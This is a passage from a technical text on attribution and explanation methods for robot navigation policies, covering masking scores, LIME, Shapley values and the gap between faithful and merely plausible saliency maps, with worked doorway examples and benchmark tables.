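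This explains why the maps were clear for "stairs" and scattered for "move forward". The internal state at a patch showing stairs plausibly resembles the word "stairs", but there is little reason for any patch's state to resemble "forward". Even if the robot moved forward only because of the stairs, they could score low on the map for "forward".

### Hiding regions and running the policy again

The methods so far work from numbers inside the network. A perturbation method instead hides part of the input and runs the policy again.

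Li and colleagues did this with whole objects because their pixel maps were vague. They painted over one object with the background colour and computed Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a), where s_o is the screen without the object. The result is positive if the object raised the action's expected reward and negative if the object lowered it. They count 2k runs of the network for k objects, although the original screen needs only one run.

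Hiding one part of the input at a time fails when either of two parts is enough to produce the action. If either the tiles or the fridge edge is enough to make the robot turn left, hiding just one of them changes nothing, so both score 0. The Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which Zhang and colleagues developed on a robot arm, therefore hides random combinations of parts.

1. Run the policy on the original image and record its action.
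2. Draw a random mask, which decides for each patch independently whether to hide it.
3. Replace the hidden patches with a blurred copy of the image and run the policy again.
4. Compute δ, the squared distance between the new action and the original one.
5. Add δ to the total of every patch that this mask hid.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N masks, then divide each total by the number of times a patch can expect to be hidden.

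In symbols,

$$\mathrm{ISS}_i = \frac{1}{N\,r}\sum_{k=1}^{N} m_{ik}\,\delta_k$$

where r is the probability that a mask hides any given patch, and m_ik is 1 if mask k hid patch i and 0 if not. Zhang and colleagues justify the squared distance by assuming that the arm's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted mean. In that case, the squared distance between two means is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are.

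A navigation policy that chooses between "left" and "forward" does not fit that assumption, so Makowski and colleagues compared the planned paths:

$$\delta_k=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(a_{t+j},\tilde a^{k}_{t+j}\big)+\lambda\,\angle\big(\phi_{t+j},\tilde\phi^{k}_{t+j}\big)\Big]$$

The policy plans h moves at a time, starting at step t. After each move, a is the robot's planned position on the floor, φ is the direction it faces, and a tilde marks the same quantity under mask k. MSE is the mean squared error between the positions, ∠ is the difference in angle, and λ puts turns and forward steps on a common scale. The result is also divided by the number of masks that hid the patch. One weakness of this version is that δ can be 0 even when a mask reduces the probability of "left" from 0.9 to 0.55, because the robot turns left either way.

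In a small example of the averaging, the robot's view of the doorway has three regions (a wall, the edge of a fridge and the floor), and the developer tries four masks.

| Hidden regions | Shift of the path |
|---|---|
| wall | 0.9 |
| fridge edge | 0.1 |
| wall and fridge edge | 1.2 |
| fridge edge and floor | 0.1 |

Two masks hid the wall, so its score is (0.9 + 1.2)/2 = 1.05. Three masks hid the fridge edge, so its score is (0.1 + 1.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.47. The floor's score is 0.1.

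The wall scores highest, which should worry the developer. The fridge edge's score of 0.47 overstates its influence, because hiding it alone moves the path by only 0.1. Most of its score comes from the one mask that also hid the wall. If the developer had used only that mask, the wall and the fridge edge would both have scored 1.2, and she could not have told whether the robot was following the wall colour or had spotted the fridge.

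The floor, by contrast, seems unimportant only because no mask happened to hide it together with the wall. If hiding the floor never makes any difference and the developer runs all eight combinations, including the one that hides nothing, the scores become 1.05 for the wall, 0.65 for the fridge edge and 0.55 for the floor.

More masks have therefore spread the borrowed credit evenly without removing it, because every region now appears with the wall half the time. The average shift over all eight combinations is 0.55, which is also the score of the floor, even though the floor has no effect. Subtracting this average leaves 0.5 for the wall, 0.1 for the fridge edge and 0 for the floor. Zhang and colleagues use the scores to rank patches, and they point out that subtracting the average does not change the ranking. But it would be wrong to conclude from the floor's raw score of 0.55 that the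 floor matters.

Real images have too many patches to test every combination. The robot arm had three cameras with 256 patches each. If 100 random masks each hide 30% of the patches, a given patch is hidden about 30 times, and a particular wall patch is hidden with it about nine of those times. By chance, that count will often be six for one patch and twelve for another, so some irrelevant patches will look brighter than others.

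Zhang and colleagues chose 100 masks and a ratio of 0.3 because this setting disturbed the arm's actions least, which doesn't mean it produced the most accurate maps. They call the 0.3 a "keep probability" in one place and a "mask ratio" in another, so it's unclear whether each mask blurred 70% or 30% of the image.

### LIME and Shapley values, with obstacles as the parts

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also removes random combinations of parts, but then fits a simple linear formula to the results. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

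$$\sum_k \pi_k\Big[f(z_k)-\beta_0-\sum_i\beta_i z_{ki}\Big]^2$$

Here z_ki is 1 if altered input k still contains part i and 0 if not, and f(z_k) is the output for that input. β₀ is a constant, and βᵢ is the score of part i. The weight π_k is larger for altered inputs closer to the original, as *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* describes. If all eight masks from the doorway get equal weight, removing the wall adds 1.0 to the shift, removing the fridge edge adds 0.2 and removing the floor adds nothing. The background of 0.55 disappears because the formula separates the regions' effects.

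Halilović and Krivić, in *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN*, used LIME on TIAGo, a wheeled robot. Its global planner draws a route to the goal, and a local planner adjusts the route every 200 milliseconds using a small map of nearby obstacles. To explain an adjustment, they divided the map into obstacle segments, replaced random sets of segments with free space and reran the local planner each time. They defined f as the local path's deviation from the global route, calculated by adding up the distance from each point on the local path to the nearest point on the route.

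In one test, a rubbish bin suddenly blocked the doorway TIAGo was heading for, and the robot took another doorway formed by a box and a table. LIME gave positive coefficients to the bin and to a rectangular obstacle, and the bin's was larger. Without the bin, the robot would have kept to its route. In another test, a chair blocked the only doorway, and TIAGo stopped and turned on the spot. The chair's coefficient was again positive, but the wall's was negative, because without the wall the planner could have drawn a path around the chair and deviated further. A heatmap that shows only the strength of the coefficients would not show this difference in sign.

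These explanations are easier to understand than most in this section, since readers don't have to interpret pixels to understand "the bin made the robot swerve". They require a planner that always gives the same path for the same map. Halilović and Krivić excluded planners that sample paths at random, because a change in the path could then be due to chance. A change in the output of a VLM that samples its words could also be due to chance.

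LIME was also too slow to explain every adjustment, so the researchers used it to make 360 pairs of obstacle maps and explanation images and trained an image-generating network on 240 of them. The network produces an explanation in 0.25 seconds, slightly slower than the planner. But it predicts LIME's image without querying the planner, so in an unusual room it could produce a convincing image unrelated to the path. The researchers checked the images by eye and did not systematically test very complex surroundings.

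Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The value for part i is

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

P is the set of all n parts, S is any group of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the result for that group. The fraction makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the parts could join. In the doorway example, v(S) is the shift when the developer hides S. Hiding the wall adds 0.9 if the fridge edge is still visible and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 if the edge is already hidden, so the wall gets the average, 1.0. The fridge edge gets the average of 0.1 and 0.3, which is 0.2, and the floor gets 0. The values add up to 1.2, the shift when everything is hidden.

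| Region | ISS, one mask | ISS, four masks | ISS, all eight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| fridge edge | 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| floor | not tested | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0 |

The difficulty is that the number of groups doubles with every added part. A lidar, which measures distances by laser, has more than 10¹⁰⁸ groups if it has 360 beams. Combining the beams into twelve sectors reduces this to 4,096, which a computer can manage. The developer also has to decide what reading to substitute for a hidden sector. If she enters "nothing in range", the robot receives a reading of open space, which could attract it, so the score would partly reflect the substituted reading.

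SHAP is a family of methods for approximating Shapley values. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they limit the number of groups sampled, and one of them, Kernel SHAP, builds on LIME. DeepSHAP instead passes contributions back through the network layer by layer, so it needs access to the network's internals. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020) used DeepSHAP for a drone because the full calculation took too much computation, and *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied it to a drone's depth images.

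The choice of v also matters. Some agents estimate how well they will do from each position, and a developer might compute Shapley values for that estimate. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) warns that such values explain the agent's prediction and not its performance. If the tiles raise the fridge robot's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, they get credit for the 0.3 increase, but the robot might find just as many fridges without seeing the tiles, by using other cues.

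### A method that follows the stages of an instruction

The stage-aware method of Yao and colleagues looks for evidence in past images as well as the current one. It begins with the product of attention and gradient:

$$M_t(i,j)=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\alpha_{l,h}\left[A_{l,h,t}(i,j)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{l,h,t}(i,j)}\right]_+$$

A is the attention from word i of the instruction to patch j of image t, in layer l and head h. F is the chosen action's score before it is converted to a probability. The brackets with the plus sign set negative values to 0, and α gives more weight to heads with larger gradients. The researchers used layers 8 to 15. The result is one table for each past or current image, with a row for each word and a column for each patch. A high entry might link "fridge" to a patch that shows a white door.

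The formula discards negative values, and with them the evidence against the action. The table also covers only attention from the instruction's words to the image. It omits any direct link between an image patch and the model's output, such as when an empty corridor is reason enough to go forward.

The next step estimates which part of the instruction each image belongs to. The method adds up each row and divides by the total, which gives p_t(i), the share of word i in image t. It then computes the average position of these shares in an instruction of L words:

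$$\mu_t=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{i-1}{L-1}\,p_t(i)$$

The first word counts as 0 and the last as 1. For "pass the table, enter the kitchen", an image whose evidence is all on "table" gets 0.4, and one whose evidence is all on "kitchen" gets 1. If the evidence is split equally between the two, the result is 0.7, which falls between "enter" and the second "the", though neither word has any evidence. The estimate also comes from the attribution it is meant to improve, so an error in the attribution leads to an error in the estimated stage.

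Past images then receive weights according to how close their stage is to that of the current image, T:

$$\gamma_t=\frac{\exp(-|\mu_T-\mu_t|/\tau)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T-1}\exp(-|\mu_T-\mu_s|/\tau)}$$

τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and the researchers set it to 0.25. If the current image is at 0.75 and three past images are at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, their weights are 0.06, 0.29 and 0.65. The method uses them to average the word shares of the past images into p̄(i), and then adjusts the current table:

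$$\tilde M_T(i,j)=M_T(i,j)\,\big[\delta+(1-\delta)\,\bar p(i)\big], \qquad \delta=0.7$$

This adjustment is slight. The shares p̄ add up to 1 over the whole instruction, so in a 29-word instruction the average share is about 0.03, which makes the factor in brackets 0.71. For a word that holds a fifth of all the past evidence, the factor is 0.76. Adding this step alone raised precision on one benchmark only slightly, from 41.8% to 43.3%. The adjustment also doesn't show the past evidence itself, so when the robot stops for a television that has left its view, the developer has to look at the earlier image's table to find the television.

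Finally, a spatial filter cleans up the map. The method adds up each column of the adjusted table to get g(j), the total for patch j. An existing filter D reduces isolated bright patches on the assumption that they are noise, but it can also remove small things that matter, such as "the picture on the wall" in one of the paper's examples. Yao and colleagues therefore protect some patches:

$$g^{*}(j)=g(j)-\big(1-s(j)\big)\big[g(j)-D(g)(j)\big]_+,\qquad s(j)=\max_i\sqrt{q(i\,|\,j)\;q(j\,|\,i)}$$

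q(i | j) is the share of patch j's total that belongs to word i, and q(j | i) is the share of word i's total that falls on patch j. The protection s(j) is high if the patch and some word are linked mainly to each other. Suppose a patch has a total of 1 and D would reduce it to 0.2. With a protection of 0.9 it keeps 0.92, and with 0.1 it keeps 0.28.

The filter makes the map look more like what a person would point to, without any further check on the policy, so it could have made the map less faithful. However, masking the highlighted regions reduced the action's probability more with the filter than without it.

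### What each family needs and what it costs

| Method | Access needed | Work per decision | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | gradients | one run forward and one back | Which slight changes would alter the action's score? |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | N runs forward and back | How does the score build up between a corrupted input and the real one? |
| Attention | internal weights | one run | Where did the network take information from? |
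| Attention times gradient | internal weights and gradients | one run forward and one back | Which of that information supported the action? |
| TAM | internal states and output layer | one run | Which parts of the input match the word produced? |
| ISS | repeated queries | one run per mask, often 100 | How far does the action move when regions disappear? |
| LIME | repeated queries | one run per altered input | How much does each part add, if effects simply add up? |
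| Shapley values | repeated queries (DeepSHAP: internals) | up to 2ⁿ runs for n parts | What is each part's share of the total change? |

The methods that need a single run are attractive on a moving robot if the developer has the network's weights. However, they need extra memory, because the computer has to keep a large model's intermediate results to calculate gradients. Yao and colleagues ran their method on a walking humanoid robot but do not report how long an explanation took.

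Repeated queries are much slower. One run of the robot-arm policy took 0.079 seconds, while an ISS map with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds. In that time, a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel about 2.6 m before the map for its left turn was ready. The time grew in proportion to the number of masks, reaching 10.4 seconds for 200. Zhang and colleagues' procedure can reduce computation by making maps only for every few frames and interpolating between them. This is reasonable for an arm that moves smoothly, but riskier for a robot that turns 30 degrees between two images. Past images also add to the computing time, since a VLN policy has several of them in which evidence could be hidden.

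Repeated queries are the only option in the table that works with a vendor-supplied model. Zhou and colleagues reported a cost of $0.21 per VLN episode for Claude Opus 5.5, so repeating every call 100 times would bring an episode to about $21.

Some explanations are needed only after the event, and Zhang and colleagues recommend ISS for these checks. The insurer asking about the glass door can wait five seconds for a map, as long as the robot recorded the images, the instruction and the state of its memory.

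## Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Suppose the robot looking for a fridge turns left at the doorway because the wall beside it is pale green, as most kitchen walls were in its training homes. The developer explains the turn with two attribution methods. One map highlights the wall, and the other highlights a strip of fridge door visible through the doorway. When she repaints the wall white, the robot goes straight on, but when she removes the fridge instead, it still turns left. The second map is therefore false, although it looks more plausible because a robot searching for a fridge ought to respond to a fridge.

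The wall map is faithful because it matches what drove the policy, but it isn't plausible. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it matches what a person would expect, and the fridge map does this better. A developer who believes the fridge map will release a robot that fails in houses with white kitchens. She can judge plausibility by looking at the map, but to judge faithfulness she has to change something and see what the robot does.

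### Forty-six claims about game-playing agents

For a long time, researchers mostly judged saliency maps just by looking at them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers for claims that used saliency maps as evidence about the behaviour of game-playing agents. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers, all about Atari games. In every claim, researchers took the bright areas to show the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. They ran further experiments for only three claims, and one of those experiments just collected more saliency maps. Some claims were impossible to refute, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

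Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own. They used versions of the games in which they could set the position of every object, so the game itself drew each altered picture. They made saliency maps before and after each change.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap through the bricks, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the valuable top layers. The map was bright at the tunnel, which fits a popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel dimmed if it moved left and brightened if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

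The second game was Amidar, in which the agent must cover a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure, so perhaps the agent was using the score to tell how far along its route it was. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, often because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the changes in reward and brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

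The third hypothesis came from the researchers' impression that enemies in Amidar become brighter as they approach the player. The researchers found no substantial relationship over 1,000 frames. One of the five enemies showed a weak correlation in the expected direction (−0.28), but it shrank to −0.03 when the researchers themselves moved the enemies.

The map in the Breakout experiment may still have been faithful. If the agent depended on bricks at particular places on the screen, the brightness should have changed. But people had read the map as showing that the agent was aiming at tunnels, and that interpretation failed. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing it hurt the agent's play, but the brightness didn't show which changes would do so. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, and that an explanation needs further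 evidence. A bright patch on the green wall would therefore give the developer a good reason to repaint the wall as a test, but it would not establish what the robot is doing.

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, are more positive. They used guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, to find two programming errors in an Atari agent that was scoring well despite them. The map showed that only one of the network's two branches was learning. But they judged all their maps by eye, and the Grad-CAM maps, which are supposed to highlight what matters for a particular action, had no visible connection to the action chosen. Their evidence supports using maps to check whether a network has learned to recognise things, but not to explain why a robot made a particular left turn.

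### Erasing words from a route description

A more systematic test deletes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the decision changes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, applied this to the words of VLN instructions. The agent's memory is an obstacle. If they deleted "living room" from the instruction at the second step, the agent would already have read those words at the first step and could still use them. Their procedure avoids this problem:

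1. Run the agent with the full instruction, record its actions, and compute an explanation for the decision at step t.
2. Delete the k words with the highest scores.
3. Start again from the beginning with the shortened instruction, but force the agent to repeat its recorded actions so that it sees the same images.
4. At step t, compare the agent's preferred action and the probabilities with the original ones.

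They also ran it the other way round, keeping only the top k words and deleting the rest. If p(a | I) is the probability of the original action given the full instruction I, and R is the set of top words, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness}=p(a\,|\,I)-p(a\,|\,I\setminus R),\qquad \mathrm{sufficiency}=p(a\,|\,I)-p(a\,|\,R)$$

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, because the decision depends on the top words, and a low sufficiency score, because those words are nearly enough on their own. Chen and colleagues also counted how often the preferred action changed. On the R2R benchmark, they set k to 4, the average number of words that human annotators had marked for one decision.

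The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed in R2R houses the agents had not seen in training. Rec-VLN-BERT is a transformer and EnvDrop is a recurrent network. Both are older policies that pick from a set of nearby viewpoints.

| Method | Rec-VLN-BERT, top words erased | Rec-VLN-BERT, only top words kept | EnvDrop, top words erased | EnvDrop, only top words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
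| Attention weights | 28.7 | 47.0 | 21.3 | 49.8 |
| Attention with vector norms | 29.4 | 46.0 | 26.7 | 46.0 |
| Plain gradient | 36.3 | 41.0 | 25.1 | 47.7 |
| Gradient times input | 35.4 | 42.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 36.0 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1 | 31.1 | 49.4 | 35.8 |

Integrated gradients came first in every column. On RxR, a benchmark with much longer instructions, they again led clearly for Rec-VLN-BERT, but for EnvDrop the best method depended on the measure. Erasing the words ranked highest by gradient times input changed 76.2% of decisions, compared with 72.0% for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did better when only the top-ranked words were kept, with 23.9% of decisions changing, compared with 27.0% for gradient times input.

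That disagreement doesn't necessarily come from chance features of the data. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Suppose the robot gives "left" a probability of 0.9. It would give 0.8 if it saw only the kitchen tiles or only the fridge edge, and 0.4 if it saw only the open doorway. If the developer hides the tiles, the probability stays at 0.9 because the fridge edge is still visible. If she hides the doorway instead, it falls to 0.8.

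| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "the tiles" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| "the doorway" | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |

The doorway scores higher on comprehensiveness and the tiles score higher on sufficiency, and both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves some choices open, and that whoever uses the explanation has to justify them. The developer needs comprehensiveness to learn whether removing a cue would stop the robot from turning, and sufficiency to learn whether that cue alone could lead the robot into the wrong room.

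The benchmark results from Chen and colleagues don't include randomly chosen words for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 28.7% for attention they would have gotten by erasing any four words out of thirty.

### The dispute over attention

Makowski and colleagues call it an open question whether attention maps alone are reliable evidence, and cite a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace titled "Attention is not explanation". Attention weights do seem to have an advantage over other explanations, because the network uses them in its own calculation, whereas someone has to compute a gradient map afterwards. Chen and colleagues cite a more worrying experiment by Pruthi and colleagues. With a special training procedure, a model could rely on gender bias while its attention weights concealed this and still looked convincing to people.

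In the erasure benchmark, plain attention weights came last in every column of the table. They also did badly on RxR, although gradient times input was marginally worse on some measures for Rec-VLN-BERT. One likely reason is that the model mixes information from neighbouring words, a problem that also limits attention maps of images. A high weight on "the" may reflect information from "fridge", in which case erasing "the" would have little effect.

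Another reason is that an attention layer multiplies each word's weight by its vector, so a word's contribution also depends on the vector's length. A word with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.05, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. The vector-norm method accounts for this length, and it was slightly more faithful than plain attention for Rec-VLN-BERT and clearly more faithful for EnvDrop.

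Attention weights can still be informative in some designs. The Atari agent of Mott and colleagues receives the image only through its attention layer, so a region with almost no weight can have little effect on the agent's decisions. But for the two navigation policies that Chen and colleagues tested, a developer with access to gradients has little reason to rely on plain attention weights.

### Masking parts of the image

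Chen and colleagues tested only explanations in terms of words. For images, Yao and colleagues mask the region that a map highlights and measure the fall in the log-probability of the chosen action a*:

$$\Delta=\log q_{\text{clean}}(a^*)-\log q_{\text{masked}}(a^*), \qquad \Delta_{\text{corr}}=\Delta_{\text{salient}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_{\text{random},r}$$

Here q is the policy's probability for the action, and R is the number of random masks. If masking the wall lowers the probability of "left" from 0.6 to 0.3, Δ is log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69. If random masks lower it from 0.6 to 0.5, their Δ is 0.18, and the corrected score is 0.69 − 0.18 = 0.51.

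The correction is necessary because masking almost any part of an image can disturb a network. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking random pixels in images made a classifier's score fall quite fast at first. Without the correction, a map could look faithful merely because part of the image was masked.

Yao and colleagues obtained the following scores, in per cent, for the NaVILA policy. DEX-AR is another method that combines attention and gradients.

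| Method | R2R: masking score | R2R: precision | R2R: "F1" | RxR: masking score | RxR: precision | RxR: "F1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 14.54 | 9.12 | 11.21 | 21.13 | 7.04 | 10.56 |
| TAM | 14.92 | 7.13 | 9.65 | 23.32 | 6.24 | 9.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.66 | 35.91 | 23.68 | 27.83 | 28.62 | 28.22 |
| Stage-aware method | 31.98 | 43.70 | 36.93 | 28.46 | 42.41 | 34.06 |

On R2R, the stage-aware method has a substantial lead in the masking score. On RxR, it nearly ties with Grad-CAM, 28.46 to 27.83. Converted back from logarithms, these scores mean that masking the region highlighted by the stage-aware method left the action with about 75.2% of the probability it had under random masks, compared with 75.7% for Grad-CAM. The table gives no error margins, so this half-point difference is weak evidence that the stage-aware method is better. Yao and colleagues also tested two other policies,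 but for those they report only the gains over DEX-AR, so we don't know whether Grad-CAM would come as close.

The gap in the last column is much wider, at 34.06 against 28.22. This "F1" is the harmonic mean of the masking score, which measures faithfulness, and precision. To calculate precision, Yao and colleagues label the objects in each image, use a separate network to estimate how relevant each kind of object is to the instruction, and check how much of the highlighted area falls on relevant objects. This "semantic alignment", as they call it, measures plausibility, because the calculation doesn't use the policy's behaviour. With the stage-aware method's precision on RxR, Grad-CAM would have had an F1 of 33.6, so nearly all of the gap comes from alignment.

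Alignment also favours the stage-aware method by design. That method builds its map from links between the instruction's words and the image, so the map will very probably fall on things the instruction mentions. Even its basic version, without the filter and the adjustment for stages, had much higher precision than Grad-CAM on R2R. A method that outlined every object named in the instruction would do very well on this measure without using the policy.

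For the robot that follows green walls, the combined score can be higher for the wrong map. Suppose the true map, which highlights the wall, has a masking score of 0.70 and a precision of 0.02, because the instruction mentions a fridge and not a wall. The false map has a masking score of 0.05 and a precision of 0.90. The true map's F1 is then 0.04 and the false map's is 0.09. Precision is worth reporting in a separate column, because combining it with the masking score hides the cases a developer is looking for.

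### Agreement with human annotations

Makowski and colleagues compared the masking method ISS with integrated gradients, using regions they had marked by hand at 200 decision points as the standard. The table shows the share of each method's most strongly highlighted pixels that lay inside those regions.

| Policy | Top 1%: ISS | Top 1%: integrated gradients | Top 10%: ISS | Top 10%: integrated gradients | Top 50%: ISS | Top 50%: integrated gradients |
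|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

At the peak of the maps, ISS matched the annotations better than integrated gradients did, except on NaVILA, where the two methods were almost equal at 1% and integrated gradients led from 10% onwards. The table has no score for a random map. If 40% of the highlighted half of an image lies in marked regions, those regions cover at least a fifth of the image. A random map would then score at least 0.2, which makes the lower values in the table look less impressive.

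These figures measure plausibility, and a low value could have several causes. The explanation method might be bad. The annotators might have missed something useful, such as the free floor in front of the robot. Or the explanation might correctly show that the policy relies on things it should ignore. Makowski and colleagues lean towards this last cause, writing that the policies are about as sensitive to cues a person would call irrelevant as to relevant ones, perhaps because of chance correlations in the training data.

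A developer who chose her explanation method by how well it agreed with people could therefore reject the only one that had found the fault in her robot. If annotators marked the fridge, the map that highlighted the green wall would score close to 0.

The choice of explanation method also affects how the policies rank. At the top 1%, NaVILA ranks last of the four policies under ISS but second under integrated gradients.

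Makowski and colleagues also compared their word-deletion results with the parts of the instructions that people had marked at 100 decision points. They used only ISS for this comparison, so the figures show differences between policies, not between methods. The most influential word was in the marked part in 51% of cases for CorrectNav, 42% for AwareVLN, 41% for DualVLN and 34% for NaVILA. Values were often low because an instruction mentioned the same thing twice and the policy reacted to the mention outside the marked part. If the route passes two doors, reacting to the "wrong" door in the text may be harmless. The researchers don't consider this test a strong indicator of what a policy focuses on.

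Putting the human explanation through the same erasure test can show whether the explanation or the policy is at fault. Chen and colleagues did this with words that annotators had marked for each decision, and compared them with an equal number of words chosen by integrated gradients. Both policies they tested depended less on the annotators' words. In unseen R2R houses, erasing those words changed 36.7% of Rec-VLN-BERT's decisions, while erasing the words chosen by integrated gradients changed 49.1%. For EnvDrop, the figures were 28.3% and 50.2%.

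This is good evidence that a policy can rely on different information than people consider important, and that the calculated explanation can be the more accurate one. Chen and colleagues go further and infer that Rec-VLN-BERT used other words for most of the decisions that did not change after the erasure. But the images alone may have been enough, as in a hallway with only one exit, where the robot hardly needs the words.

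### Masked images are unlike training images

Most of the evidence for faithfulness in this section comes from damaged inputs, and a network's reaction to these may reveal little about how it normally works. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects strongly, calling the model's behaviour on such inputs extrapolation. If a grey rectangle covers the green wall, the robot may stop turning left because the rectangle looks like a closed door, even if the wall's colour never affected its decision to turn.

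Subtracting the effect of random masks removes part of this problem, but only if the random masks disturb the network in the same way as the mask being tested. That is doubtful if the tested mask is a solid block and the random ones are scattered specks. Another precaution is to use a gentler replacement, which is why Zhang and colleagues blur the hidden patches. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a study of image classifiers, ran its masking test with both an average colour and blur, because the results depend on the replacement. Chen and colleagues averaged the results of deleting words and of replacing them with a placeholder.

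Some researchers retrain the network on masked images so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that several attribution methods did hardly better than random rankings in an early benchmark of this kind. Retraining takes a lot of computation for navigation, where even the simple agents of Dwivedi and colleagues needed 300 million steps. It also produces a different network, which may have learned to use other cues, so the test no longer concerns the robot that turned left. A generative model can instead fill the masked area with realistic content, but then the developer has to check that model as well.

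In a simulator, the developer can do better by repainting the wall or removing the fridge and rendering the scene again, much as Atrey and colleagues did with their games. This avoids putting a grey rectangle in the image, and the result concerns the wall's colour instead of a set of pixels. She still has to be careful about what else changes, since moving the robot to a different doorway, for instance, would also change its view of everything else. Atrey and colleagues add that repeated changes would not work well for agents with a recurrent memory, such as the GRU robot, so she should restart the search for each new colour.

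Because of this objection, we shouldn't take the size of any masking score literally, or choose a method because of a lead as small as the one on RxR. The objection matters less when methods tested with the same masks differ widely, as integrated gradients and attention do, but the masks could still affect some methods more than others.

### Masking tests favour masking methods

A method like ISS finds the regions whose removal changes the action. A test that removes regions and measures how much the action changes therefore uses the same criterion that ISS uses to select regions.

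This concern has mathematical support. *DeepFaith* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an explanation built from the effects of perturbations gets the best possible score on ten common perturbation-based measures. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that if someone searched by brute force for the masking order with the best test score, that order would itself be a valid explanation, close to those from existing masking methods.

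An explanation method may score better on a test that shares its assumptions. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) modified RISE, a masking method for explaining image classifiers, to correct for the fact that masked images are unfamiliar to the classifier. It also corrected the masking test. On one network, the corrected method improved on the original by 14% in the ordinary test and by 25% in the corrected test. The larger gain may mean that the corrected test is better at detecting a real improvement, or that it favors methods that share its assumptions.

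For navigation, the objection is weaker than it first seems. The erasure benchmark by Chen and colleagues includes only attention and gradient methods. So does the comparison by Yao and colleagues, except for TAM, which uses the network's internal states. None of these is a masking method, so none could have gained from being one. Makowski and colleagues' comparison does include ISS, a masking method, but it judged the methods against human annotations.

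The objection does apply to the robot-arm results of Zhang and colleagues. They altered irrelevant regions of the image in 1,000 episodes and checked whether the saliency map changed more when the arm's action changed more. For three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. ISS had an advantage because it calculates its map from changes in the action, and attention does not. Still, if faithfulness means that hiding a region would change the action, measuring that directly is a reasonable way to explain an action, although the test can't independently confirm the explanation.

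We don't yet know whether ISS or the stage-aware method explains NaVILA's decisions more faithfully, and that is the comparison that would help most. Yao and colleagues left ISS out of their table and argued that extending it to VLN would take a lot of computation because it needs repeated runs. Makowski and colleagues ran ISS on NaVILA, the same policy Yao and colleagues used, but scored it against human marks.

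## What an agent's memory contains and what the agent uses

The tests so far change a policy's inputs and measure its outputs. A developer who has the network's weights can also examine its internal values, such as the 512 numbers in the fridge robot's memory. Even if she can calculate the colour of the nearest wall from these numbers almost without error, the robot may not use wall colour to steer.

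In a GRU agent, the last layer computes a score for each action from the memory:

$$y_a=\sum_{i=1}^{512} w_{ai}\,h_i+b_a$$

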